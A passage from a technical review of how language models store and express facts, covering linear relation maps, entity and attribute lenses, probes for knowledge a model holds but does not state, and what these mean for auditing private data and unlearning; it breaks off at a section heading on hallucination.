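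The two results are compatible because the experimenters had largely decided where the model could store facts. In an earlier version of the MLP swap, described in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues removed the residual connections so that information couldn't bypass the MLP, and fixed some of the attention matrices so that they couldn't store facts. Ordinary language models don't have these restrictions and may store facts in several places.

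When different ways of storing facts fit the data equally well, training seems to favour informative embeddings. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to memorise which points in a graph are connected. The points' embeddings came to reflect distances across the whole graph, even between points that never appeared together in training. A lookup table would have fitted the data equally well and been no larger, and the paper explains the preference only for a much simpler model. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that unlearning may be harder with this kind of storage because the facts depend on each other, but they didn't test this.

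The wording and order of the training texts matter too. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a 12-layer model on biographies of 100,000 invented people. When each person had one biography, with the facts always in the same order, the model could recite the texts almost perfectly. But until the employer's name came next in the text, a nearly linear probe on the model's last layer identified the employer only about 2% of the time, compared with 1.5% for always guessing the most common one. The model had apparently linked the employer to the preceding sentences rather than to the person's name. With five biographies per person, in varied wording and order, the probe was nearly 100% accurate before the text had stated any of the facts.

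The model's own answers improved in the same way. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people and asked about the other half. It got 9.7% right after training on one biography per person and 96.6% after training on the varied ones. This matters for audits of private data, which may appear in only one document. A model could then recite the document even though an auditor can't recover the fact by asking about it or by using a linear readout at the person's name. Auditors may do better with models trained on real data, since Allen-Zhu and Li also found that varied biographies of some people made facts about the others easier to extract.

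### From one layer to many

A one-layer model can store facts about a subject in the subject's embedding, but large models must first combine the several tokens that make up most names. Ravfogel and colleagues fitted linear probes to five pretrained models with 0.5 to about 14 billion parameters, using real facts instead of invented ones. For facts about people, the mean reciprocal rank of the right answer was 0.44 at the input embeddings and 0.69 at the best layer, which was usually in the second half of the network.

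They repeated the test in three of the models with facts from Wikipedia, using only those that each model could recall. At the best layer, the probes were right 53 to 55% of the time, compared with 14 to 18% for always giving the most common answer. Accuracy ranged from 30 to 40% for places of birth to about 85% for the languages a person speaks. Some of this accuracy may come from guessing based on names, which the random facts had ruled out in the small models.

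The two kinds of storage may well work together in large models. In Pythia-2.8b, the early layers look up an athlete's sport in a form that a linear map can read, and later layers could then select the requested fact much as the small MLP does for Ada. Nobody has confirmed this with the swap experiment in a large model, and Ravfogel and colleagues describe their evidence from pretrained models as correlational. But the argument about Ada and Dan doesn't depend on model size. If a model only adds the subject's vector to the relation's, a linear map can't switch between relations that share their answers.

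## Why capitals fit a linear map and fathers do not

In OLMo-3-7B, an affine relation map for capitals gives the same answer as the full model for 87.5% of countries, while a map for fathers does so for only 7.5% of people. Rohweder and colleagues measured this in October 2026, and the scores are almost the same as those from GPT-J in 2023. The capitals map was tested on only 24 countries and matched the model on 21. Sixteen of the 24 had already been used as examples in the prompt or as reference points for computing the map, so only eight were new. The score for fathers comes from more than 900 people, but for some of them the model can't recall the father, so the map has to reproduce a guess. Guesses can't be the main reason for the low score, because the map in GPT-J did just as badly on fathers that the model recalled correctly.

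Countries have one capital and people have one father, so it isn't obvious why a linear map approximates the capital relation so much better. The difference might come from how strongly the subject's name suggests the answer, how often the training data mention the two together, or how many possible answers there are. These explanations overlap, and more than one may be right.

### Answers that the name already evokes

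Rohweder and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in the model's representation of the subject and not in the relation. If the state at "Poland" already points towards "Warsaw", a linear map has little left to do. To test this without using the relation, they built a readout called the entity lens. It's a variant of the Jacobian lens, which averages Jacobians over many texts. The entity lens averages them over a few entities of the subject's type, such as other countries, in the prompt "{} is known for":

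$$\text{EL}(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i\, s$$

Here $s$ is the state at the end of the subject's name, and $J_i$ is the Jacobian from the name of reference entity $i$ to the final state of the prompt. The lens has no constant term and is computed without any questions about capitals or any country-capital pairs.

Rohweder and colleagues applied the lens at layer 17 and checked how highly it ranked the answer the model gives when asked about the relation. The median rank was about 7th for capitals and about 5,000th for fathers. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when they left out any one type of subject, such as people.

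The 0.74 comes from a contrastive version of the lens, which replaces $s$ with its difference from each reference entity, $s - s_i$. The subtraction should remove what Russia shares with Spain and Italy, such as "Europe", and keep "vodka" and "Kremlin". But it can also remove the answer. For 61 native speakers of French, the token "French" had a median rank of 47 when none of the eight reference people spoke French and 665 when all of them did. Without the subtraction, the ranks were 64 and 55. An auditor who compares a person with similar people could therefore miss a fact they share. Rohweder and colleagues prefer the version without subtraction, which correlates with faithfulness at 0.77.

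The lens and the map both use averaged Jacobians, so they might succeed on the same relations for technical reasons. A check that needs no Jacobians makes that explanation less likely. Rohweder and colleagues let OLMo-3-7B continue "{} is best known for" and "Here are some facts about {}. First," and counted how often the true answer appeared. A city's country appeared in 96% of cases, an athlete's sport in 69%, a country's capital in 29% and a person's father in 11%. By their published figures, these rates correlate with faithfulness at about 0.70 over the 14 relations they checked. But a star's constellation appeared in 48% of cases, more often than a country's capital, and its map was faithful only 47% of the time.

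In six other models, the correlation for the contrastive lens ranged from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.69 in Gemma-2-9B. The ordinary logit lens predicted faithfulness better than either entity lens in GPT-J and Qwen3-8B. The correlation also depended heavily on the neutral prompt. In Qwen3-8B, it was 0.34 with the original prompt, 0.66 with a line break in front of that prompt, and 0.70 with "Information about {}:". Rohweder and colleagues tried these variants because the first result was low, so the higher figures may be somewhat inflated.

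The lens is much worse at predicting which facts *within* a relation the map will recover. For each relation, Rohweder and colleagues correlated the answer's rank in the lens with its rank in the map's output. The median correlation was 0.235, with a range from −0.40 to 0.66. One reason is that the model sometimes seems to confuse the named entity with another. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the lens's top token was "whistlebl", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for its work on whistleblowing. For the star rho01 Cnc, the top tokens included "machining" and "CNC". An auditor who reads the model's state at an obscure name may therefore get true facts about a different entity.

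### How often the training data mention both

A model may associate a name with an answer because the training data often mention the two together. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often subjects and objects occur together in the training data of OLMo models and GPT-J. (Merullo also led the study of the capital-city vector, with different co-authors.) Across relations, these counts correlated at 0.82 with how well a linear map fit. Linear maps worked consistently once the average pair had occurred together about 1,000 times for GPT-J, 2,000 times for OLMo-7B and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. The stage of training at which the model saw the pairs didn't matter. Some relations needed fewer occurrences, and the relation between stars and their constellations didn't fit the pattern.

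The 0.82 refers to causality, the success rate of edits based on the map. Rohweder and colleagues compared document counts with *faithfulness* in OLMo-3-7B and found weaker correlations:

| Count | Correlation with faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Documents with the subject | 0.14 |
| Documents with the object | 0.57 |
| Documents with both | 0.46 |

Their counts are crude because they include any document that contains both names, however far apart, and miss documents that use a different spelling or a nickname. This and the different measure of linearity could each explain part of the gap between 0.46 and 0.82.

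Frequency also seems to matter within a relation. Rohweder and colleagues exchanged parts between maps for 22 countries. The capital map found the capitals of 7 of the 9 countries in the original dataset, but only 5 of the 13 that the researchers had added. The added countries are rarer in text, though the model could recall all their capitals. Some of the wrong answers were famous cities with a link to the country, such as Paris for Morocco and Geneva for Switzerland. Auditors often look for rare facts, such as a private person's address, and a linear map's failure to find such a fact is especially weak evidence that the model lacks it.

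Neither study varied the training data to see whether linearity changed, and Merullo, Smith and colleagues don't claim that frequency causes it. Countries differ from most people's parents in many ways besides how often they appear in text. There is a theoretical reason to expect frequency to have an effect, though the theory assumes much simpler conditions than real training. According to *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* (2026), a model with too few dimensions to represent everything preferentially keeps combinations of inputs that are both common in the data and useful for predicting the next token. In the simplest case, priority depends on the product of frequency and usefulness. Knowing Poland's capital helps predict far more texts than knowing who one particular person's father is.

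Merullo, Smith and colleagues also trained a regression model that uses the quality of a linear map to estimate how often a term appeared in the training data. Its estimates had low error even for a language model trained on different data. This method could help auditors of models whose developers don't disclose their training data.

### How many answers there are

It is easier for a linear map to produce the right answer when there are only a few possible answers. Rohweder and colleagues measured this by the average number of subjects per answer, which ranges from 1 for fathers to 189 for the continents of landmarks. On its own, this number correlated only weakly with faithfulness (0.36), but it explains where the entity lens's predictions are wrong. Faithfulness was 29 percentage points higher than the lens predicted for the gender of a first name and 24 points higher for the continent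 of a landmark. A name needn't evoke "female" strongly for a map to choose correctly between two genders. For fathers, mothers and CEOs, faithfulness was 26 to 38 points lower than predicted.

The number of subjects per answer can't explain the difference between capitals and fathers, because it is about 1 for both. The same is true of six other relations:

| Relation | Facts in the dataset | Median rank in the entity lens | Faithfulness |
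|---|---|---|---|
| Country to largest city | 24 | 6 | 92% |
| Country to capital | 24 | 7 | 88% |
| Lead singer to band | 21 | 31 | 86% |
| Superhero to person | 100 | 420 | 50% |
| Pokémon to its next evolution | 44 | 2,800 | 32% |
| Person to father | 991 | 5,100 | 7% |
| Person to mother | 994 | 15,000 | 7% |
| Company to CEO | 298 | 32,000 | 5% |

Within this group, relations with few facts, and so few possible answers, mostly do better. But their subjects are also well known, and ranking the relations by their lens results gives almost exactly the same order as ranking them by faithfulness. These data can't separate the effects of fewer answers and more famous subjects.

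The results conflict less than they seem to with the 2023 finding of Merullo and colleagues that models use offset vectors only for one-to-one relations. The map for athletes' sports reaches 95% with 64 athletes per sport, while the map for fathers, a nearly one-to-one relation, reaches 7%. A many-to-one relation rules out an exact offset, because all basketball players would need the same vector, just as Bolivia and Peru would in word vectors. It doesn't rule out an exact affine map, because a matrix $W$ can take two players with different states $s_1$ and $s_2$ to the same answer as long as $W(s_1 - s_2) = 0$, so that their differences don't affect the output. The low score for fathers is also consistent with the 2023 finding, which made being one-to-one a necessary condition but not a sufficient one. People might take from that finding the broader claim that one-to-one relations are the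 ones that models encode linearly, which the newer results do contradict.

### When the first token is "University"

Some of the high scores come from the way researchers count correct answers. They usually compare only the first token, and the names of 29 of the 69 universities in the dataset begin with "University". OLMo-3-7B gives "University" as its first token for 54 of 91 people. A map that returned this token for everyone would have a faithfulness of 59%, the same as the actual map. An auditor could conclude from this score that the model's knowledge of people's universities is fairly easy to read, even though the map may not identify any university.

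First names cause a similar problem. In the dataset, 58% of the distinct fathers share their first token with at least one other father, and 61% of the mothers share theirs with another mother. The very low scores for parents are therefore, if anything, too high.

Years gave an even more misleading result. The maps for the years presidents were born and elected at first had a faithfulness of 100%, but only because the tokenizer separates a year's digits from the space before them, and the model and the map had both predicted the space. After Rohweder and colleagues moved the space into the prompt, the scores fell to 74% and 79%. With the uncorrected scores, the main correlation between lens and faithfulness would have been 0.42 instead of 0.74. The correction is clearly right, but such a large change from two of 28 relations is worrying.

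A map can also score well by reproducing the model's errors. When Valer and colleagues prompted Gemma-2-2B for the language of a sentence in the format that Jacobian maps require, its answers were strongly biased towards "Arabic" and "Swahili". The map's F1 score was 0.48 against the model's answers and 0.01 against the correct ones.

Still, these problems can't explain all of the variation between relations. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* also measured how well a linear map fits the model's final state vector, without decoding any tokens. Across 28 relations, this fit correlated with faithfulness at 0.86 to 0.90 in four models.

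### Exchanging the parts of two maps

In the exchange by Rohweder and colleagues, the capital map still named 12 of the 22 capitals with the subject term, $\beta W s$, of the largest-city map, as many as with its own. This suggests an additive reading, in which the score of a city $t$ is

$$\text{score}_t = a_t(\text{country}) + c_t(\text{relation})$$

For China, $a_t$ would be high for both Beijing and Shanghai, and $c_t$ would decide between them. Since $c_t$ is the same for every country, the constant of the capital map has to favour Beijing over Shanghai, Ottawa over Toronto, and so on. This is possible because each city has a fixed role, and no two countries share a pair of cities with the roles reversed. The invented town of the last section had such a reversal. Ben was Ada's teacher and Dan's neighbour, and Cem was Dan's teacher and Ada's neighbour, which made addition impossible.

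If this reading is right, the map produces Beijing by combining "strongly associated with China" with "a capital city", which the model may store separately. An auditor checking whether unlearning has removed a fact would then need to consider that a map could reconstruct the fact from associations the developer never meant to remove.

Addition only partly describes the maps. If the subject term did not depend on the question, a term taken from any other question about the country should work equally well. Of the 12 capitals that the unmodified map found, 11 were still found after the exchange with the largest-city map, but only 6 when Rohweder and colleagues took the subject term from a question about currencies, and 7 when they used the entity lens. The constant also depends slightly on the countries used to compute it. Over 500 random choices of countries, the unmodified map found 10.7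 capitals on average and the mixed map found 9.7.

For athletes, the entity lens got 21 of 24 sports right, compared with 22 for the map's own subject term. This test is easier because there are few sports and the constant alone gets 6 right. Fathers and mothers would be the most informative pair, since 748 people in the dataset have both and the answers are of the same kind. However, the maps for parents hardly ever produce the right name, so there is nothing useful to exchange between them.

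### Maps that read properties

If maps for different relations share much of their content, it should be possible to store them together in far less space. Christ and colleagues tested this with the 47 relations in GPT-J. The matrices have 47 × 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 788 million. They replaced them with a small network that builds every matrix from shared parts:

$$W_r = A\, C_r\, B^\top$$

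$B^\top$ reduces the subject's state to, for example, 100 dimensions, and $A$ expands the result to 4,096 again. Both are the same for all relations. Only the small matrix $C_r$ depends on the relation, and it is a weighted sum of a few fixed matrices. With 100 dimensions for subjects, 100 for objects and 8 for relations, the network has

$$4{,}096 \times (100 + 100 + 8) + 100 \times 100 \times 8 = 931{,}968$$

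parameters. Networks with under a million parameters named the right object more often than the Jacobian maps, which average 41%.

This comparison overstates how well the networks do, because Christ and colleagues trained them on the true answers and measured the compression on the same facts. On held-out facts, a network did at least as well as always guessing the most common answer in 34 of the 47 relations, and worse in the other 13. On a larger set of 79 relations, the networks averaged 42%, compared with 30% for the constant guess. But the networks don't simply memorise. When Christ and colleagues gave each subject and object a random vector, small networks couldn't learn even the training facts, so the compression depends on structure in GPT-J's states.

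The proposed explanation is that some maps are interchangeable because they share a coarse property, such as "country of X" for cities, landmarks and ethnic groups. Another group of maps mostly repeats part of the subject's name, which is enough to get the mathematician a theorem is named after or the genus of a species. An auditor could mistake this repetition for knowledge. The groups don't always match human categories. Relations about gender split into one group for people's names and another for roles such as occupations, and relations about age had almost nothing in common.

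Christ and colleagues found that a network could produce the map of a relation it hadn't trained on only if the training set contained a nearly interchangeable relation. Arithmetic was an exception. After the network trained on relations such as "plus 6" and "minus 3", its maps for unseen numbers were right 96% of the time.

Properties may also partly explain why fathers are so difficult. Thousands of landmarks, people and dishes have a country, so a model can use the same directions for all of them. Hardly any two people in the dataset have the same father, and no other relation needs that information. Christ and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and capitals don't fit it perfectly, since every country has its own capital. For capitals, the property might be the country itself, if Warsaw is one of the few cities that the model ties closely to Poland.

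### Wording, layers and models

The same relation can also look more or less linear depending on the model and on how the auditor asks. Valer and colleagues trained linear probes on a model's internal state for a sentence alone to predict how the model would answer a question about that sentence. When the question was what language the sentence was in, the probe's F1 score against the model's answers was 0.98 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.62 in Gemma-2-2B. Asking in Spanish or Italian lowered the score in Gemma by 12.5 points on average, while in Llama only Italian clearly lowered it, by 6.7 points.

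When Valer and colleagues tested whether a sentence is true, they varied the permitted answers between "True" and "False", "Valid" and "Invalid", and "Yes" and "No". Llama's scores barely changed, but Gemma's changed substantially, mostly in early layers. Language and tense, unlike truth, were easy to read from early layers on. Truth, language and tense are all properties of whole sentences. Facts about entities may depend less on phrasing, since Hernandez and colleagues found that it had almost no effect for capitals in GPT-J. An auditor who gets a negative result should still try several phrasings and layers.

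Differences between models raise the question of whether linearity is an accident of how training happened to arrange a model's vectors. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, proved that it isn't, at least in an idealised case. They compare two models that give exactly the same probabilities for the next token after every possible text. If the models' vectors have the same length and make use of all their dimensions, an invertible matrix $M$ converts the final states of one model into those of the other, $f = M\tilde f$. Now suppose that the first model is linear for a question $q$. Its state after subject and question is then an affine function of its state after the subject alone:

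$$f(s, q) = A f(s) + a$$

Replacing $f$ with $M\tilde f$ and multiplying by $M^{-1}$ gives

$$\tilde f(s, q) = M^{-1} A M\, \tilde f(s) + M^{-1} a$$

This is again affine, so the second model is linear for $q$ too. The full theorem also covers models whose vectors have different lengths or unused dimensions, provided that linearity refers only to the parts of the state that affect the output. In that case, offsets that are parallel in one model may not be parallel in the other, because the parts of the vectors that don't affect the output can differ freely.

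The theorem assumes that models have identical outputs, which real models never do, and it concerns the last layer, while auditors mostly read earlier ones. It also helps little with unlearning, which deliberately changes the model's output. But it fits the explanation from training data, because the data shape the probabilities a model learns, and in the idealised case those probabilities determine which relations are linear.

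## Facts a model holds but does not state

Hernandez and colleagues scored their affine relation maps only on facts that GPT-J outputs when prompted, which an auditor can get more easily by prompting the model. Two experiments tested whether facts missing from the output could be recovered. The first applied the affine maps to prompts that led GPT-J to repeat a falsehood. The second trained a probe to tell right answers from wrong ones and compared its rankings of answers with those from the model's output.

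### The attribute lens

Hernandez and colleagues computed each affine map for states at the subject's name, but they also applied it at other positions and layers. For any state $h$, they compute

$$D(\beta W h + b)$$

where $D$ turns the result into probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. They call this the attribute lens. If $\beta W$ is the identity matrix and $b$ is zero, it reduces to the logit lens. On the text "Bill Bradley was a", they applied one lens for sports and one for universities to the same states, and both gave high probabilities to attributes of Bradley, a former senator who had played basketball and studied at Princeton.

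To test the lens on falsehoods, they used two kinds of prompt. One stated twice that the capital city of England is Oslo and then began the sentence a third time. The other stated it once and added the instruction "Repeat exactly". They included only facts that GPT-J gets right without the distraction, and applied the lens at the last mention of the subject. These are the shares of 11,891 prompts of each kind for which the right answer was among the top tokens:

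| Prompt and readout | First | Top two | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, GPT-J's output | 2% | 33% | 41% |
| Repetition, attribute lens | 54% | 65% | 71% |
| Instruction, GPT-J's output | 3% | 17% | 25% |
| Instruction, attribute lens | 63% | 73% | 78% |

Without false statements in the prompt, the maps matched GPT-J's answers for 59% of subjects, averaged over relations. The lens did about as well with them, so the false statements seem to have left the state at "England" mostly intact. This fits the account in which early layers retrieve facts at the subject's name and later layers select one of them.

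### Limits of the distraction test

In this test, the prompt suppressed the facts. GPT-J would have said "London" without the sentences about Oslo, so an auditor could have recovered the fact by asking a plain question. Training that suppresses a fact might change the state at the name, and this experiment doesn't show whether the lens would still work if it did. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies a closer case, Qwen3 models trained to censor political topics. It found that asking a model to classify its own answers detected falsehoods almost as well as using an uncensored model, and that linear probes did similarly with less computation.

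Some of the facts could also be recovered from the output. After the repetitions, the right answer was GPT-J's second choice in 31% of prompts. In those cases, an auditor who could see the output scores would have found the right answer by ruling out the falsehood, without access to internal states. The lens still did better, especially after the instruction, when ruling out the falsehood would have worked for only about 17% of prompts.

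The auditor also has to know which relation to ask about. A lens for capitals shows nothing about England's currency, and building one requires several countries whose capitals the model can already name. A lens is therefore fine for checking a specific suspicion but poor for finding facts the auditor does not already suspect. The lens may also pick up a broader property than the relation it is named after, as Christ and colleagues found for affine maps in general.

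The 54% and 63% are also hard to interpret because Hernandez and colleagues don't report how often the constant $b$ alone would have given the right answer. Landmarks' continents and people's native languages make up more than a quarter of the facts that GPT-J gets right, and a few answers cover most of these facts. If the prompts have a similar mix, a lens that ignored the subject would often be right. There are also more prompts of each kind than facts in the whole dataset, so some facts must appear more than once.

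### Knowledge as ranking

The attribute lens gives one answer, which is either right or wrong. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, argue that a single answer is a poor measure of knowledge because it depends on how the model samples its text, and because a model that knows a fact should accept both "NYC" and "New York City". They define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. For a question $q$ with a set $A$ of correct answers and a set $B$ of plausible wrong ones, a scoring function $S$ gets

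$$K_q = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(q,a) > S(q,b)}{|A| \cdot |B|}$$

where $a$ is from $A$ and $b$ is from $B$. A model has perfect knowledge of a fact, according to $S$, if every correct answer outranks every wrong one. The full definition averages $K_q$ over all phrasings of the question, but the experiment used only one phrasing per fact to save computation.

External scoring functions may use only the model's token probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tried three:

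- the probability that the model generates the answer
- the same probability adjusted for the answer's length
- P(True), the probability that the model calls the answer correct when a prompt asks it to judge

Internal scoring functions may use anything computed inside the model. Gekhman and colleagues used a linear probe,

$$S(q,a) = \sigma(w \cdot h(q,a) + c)$$

where $h(q,a)$ is the internal state after the model has read the question and the answer, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability. Training sets the vector $w$ and the number $c$. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal function gets a higher average $K$ than every external function, by a statistically significant margin.

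The researchers tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. The researchers left out questions about capitals, which are too easy to guess because there are only about 200 possible answers. For each question, the model gave its most likely answer and 1,000 randomly sampled ones. For 64% of questions, the dataset's reference answer wasn't among them, so the researchers added it. Another language model judged which answers were correct. In a manual check, between 91% and 100% of the answers it accepted were correct, depending on the type of question.

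### Who makes the Volvo B58?

One question to Gemma-2-9B was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The scores were:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
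| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| $K_q$ | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs. By probability, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so the correct answer ranks higher in 3/8 of the pairs. By P(True), "Volvo Buses" ranks above three wrong answers and "Volvo" above two, for a total of five pairs. The tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" doesn't count.

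The probe's ranking is perfect, but its scores are not very convincing. It gave even the best answer a probability of less than one half, so an auditor using one half as the cutoff would have rejected all six. "Volvo" scored only 0.015 higher than "BMW Group". A random ordering of these six answers would also be perfect one time in fifteen. Both correct answers repeat the word "Volvo" from the question, so a probe that only detected this repetition would also get 8/8.

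The probe had a higher average $K$ than any external function in all twelve combinations of model and relation. On average, it beat the best external score by 40% in relative terms, equivalent to raising $K$ from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. P(True) was the best external function throughout, and did especially well in Llama. An auditor can therefore access some of what a model fails to generate by proposing answers and asking the model to judge them.

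Using the model's own samples as wrong answers puts the first two external functions at a disadvantage. A sampled answer tends to have a fairly high probability, while a reference answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples must have a low one. This can't explain the whole gap, because Gekhman and colleagues measured it against P(True), which doesn't depend on how likely the model is to produce an answer. But that comparison is also slightly uneven, because they trained the probe on 2,000 labelled questions and computed P(True) from one prompt without examples. The definition requires the probe to outperform *every* external function, and they tested only three, so a better one might narrow the gap, particularly in Llama.

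### Answers that almost never come up

In 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it. The share was 7.2% when Gekhman and colleagues required that no correct answer had appeared in any wording and that the reference answer's probability was below 1%. An answer that doesn't appear in 1,000 samples very likely has a probability below 0.3%. An auditor who only samples from the model could easily miss such facts.

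Random ranking would rarely produce this result when there are many wrong answers. Questions about spouses had roughly 200 distinct candidates on average, so the reference answer would come first by chance about 0.5% of the time. Questions with few candidates, such as the one about the Volvo, are much easier to get right by chance.

The probe is far less useful to someone who doesn't know the answer. Gekhman and colleagues let it choose the best of the 1,000 samples and compared its accuracy with that of the model's most likely answer:

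| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Most likely answer | 21.2% |
| Probe's choice among the samples | 23.7% |
| Probe's choice with the reference answer added | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

Adding the reference answer helps the probe most, but the auditor must already know that answer. Without it, the probe was right only 2.5 percentage points more often than the model's ordinary answer, and it found the right answer in only about half of the cases where the samples contained one. The method therefore suits an auditor who wants to check whether a model holds a specific, known fact, as is usual when testing whether unlearning worked.

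### Does the probe learn the task itself?

If researchers train a probe on right and wrong answers, the probe itself may learn to tell them apart, and its success would then overstate the model's knowledge. Hernandez and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method involves no training, although the constant $b$ can still reflect which answers are common.

Gekhman and colleagues removed training questions that also appeared in the test set. For spouses, they also made sure that no one who was the subject of a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse. The probe has only about one weight per coordinate of the state, and it uses the same weights for all four relations, so it couldn't store thousands of marriages. Researchers often prefer such simple probes, but *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that this preference is disputed. A more powerful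 probe can better estimate how much information a state contains.

A second precaution guards against the probe learning to detect familiar questions rather than right answers. If it had trained on whatever the model answered, most of the right answers would have come from questions the model knew and most of the wrong ones from questions it didn't. Gekhman and colleagues therefore trained it mostly on questions the model could answer, with one right and one wrong answer to each. They also compared only answers to the same question, so recognising easy questions didn't help the probe.

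This training method could also have taught the probe simply to prefer likely answers. The right answer was always the model's most likely one, and the wrong answer was sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely answers more common. But then the probe should have ranked answers much as the model's own probabilities do, and it couldn't have ranked first any answer that the model never generates.

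The precautions don't rule out cues in the answers themselves. The reference answers come from Wikidata, so they name real people and companies in a standard form, while some of the models' wrong answers may be garbled or invented names. A probe that can recognise a real author would then often rank the right answer first, even if the model doesn't connect that author with the book. Pairing the same answers with a different book could test this. If the real author still came first, the probe would be judging the name alone. Gekhman and colleagues report no such test, and no control with random labels or another model's states. Their controls make it unlikely that the probe contains the facts, but they don't show how much of the 40% gap reflects the model's knowledge.

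### Tests on other models and on later events

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran one of the missing controls on a related task. They trained linear probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer it correctly, using either that model's own states or another model's. If the other model's states work equally well, the probe can't be relying on anything specific to the first model. In tests on Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, probes on the model's own states had no clear advantage on factual questions for two of the three models.

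However, the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of these questions, so a probe that detects whether Gemma knows something also predicts quite well whether Llama does. Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The model's own states gave better predictions on the factual questions in this set, closing about 5% of the distance between the best outside probe and a perfect score. This advantage appeared in early to middle layers and grew with depth, which fits the idea that the model retrieves facts as it processes the question through its layers. The model's own states gave no advantage on mathematics questions.

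For auditors, this means that most of a probe's success at predicting whether a model will be right may come from how hard or familiar the question is. The result doesn't carry over directly to *Inside-Out*, where the probe has to choose between answers to the same question. The same control would be easy to run there, but it would need care. A probe using another model's states might rank "Volvo Buses" first simply because that model encodes the fact too.

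Comparing facts in the training data with facts the model can't have learned gives a cleaner test. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested linear probes on OLMo 2, whose training data are public. Without examples in the prompt, the probes gave correct answers an average score of 71 to 83% for facts in the training data and 51 to 64% for events after the model's release. Probes that only recognised plausible answers should have done about equally well on both, so the gap supports the view that probes draw on what the model has learned.

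The support is limited because the two groups of questions also differ in subject and source. Ye and colleagues kept only the questions about later events that none of three OLMo 2 models answered correctly in any of eleven attempts, which removes the ones that are easy to guess. With five examples in the prompt, the probe's score for one of the two sets of later events rose to 70% in the largest model, close to its 75% for academic facts from the training data.

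Ye and colleagues also report that the models encode rare facts with 84% separability but state them only 54% of the time. The gap is not a reliable measure of hidden knowledge, because the first figure is a probe's average score and the second is accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Gekhman and colleagues' definition avoids this problem by using the same measure for internal states and outputs.

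### Hidden, or hard to recall?

Even if the model does hold these facts, its internal states may not be the only way to access them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that the model may just need a better context. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using only the models' answers. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it after reading the text that precedes it in the article. For the fact to count as known, the model must also answer four ordinary questions about it, two of which ask for the subject instead of the object.

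GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to directly recall roughly a quarter to a third of all facts. The definitions widen this gap, because a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds at either of two tasks, but counts as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. The definitions less easily explain the difference between rare and popular facts. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from rarely visited pages and 99.5% of those from popular pages, but it could directly recall only 63.3% of the encoded rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the encoded popular ones.

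When the models could reason before answering, they recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those they hadn't encoded. Reasoning therefore seems mostly to help with retrieval. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) similarly found that reasoning produces correct answers that are practically unreachable without it, even for simple questions with nothing to work out. *Inside-Out* sampled its 1,000 attempts per question using prompts that asked only for the answer, so some of the facts that never appeared there might well appear if the model could reason first.

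An auditor without access to internal states may still be able to elicit these facts by supplying the text that would normally come before them, or by letting the model reason. Rephrasing the question is unlikely to help much, since Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 comparisons. However, in *Thinking to Recall*, models that made up facts while reasoning were more likely to give a wrong final answer.

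## Linear maps and invented entities

A linear readout always produces an answer, even though a language model can say that it doesn't know a fact. An affine relation map for countries, for example, gives some token the highest score whatever vector an auditor applies it to. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), Lu, Liu and colleagues suspect that something similar makes models invent answers. They hypothesize that when one map fits a whole relation, it can produce a plausible object for any subject, known or not. When no such map fits, they expect the model to refuse more often because it has no easy way to produce an object.

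### Three thousand questions without an answer

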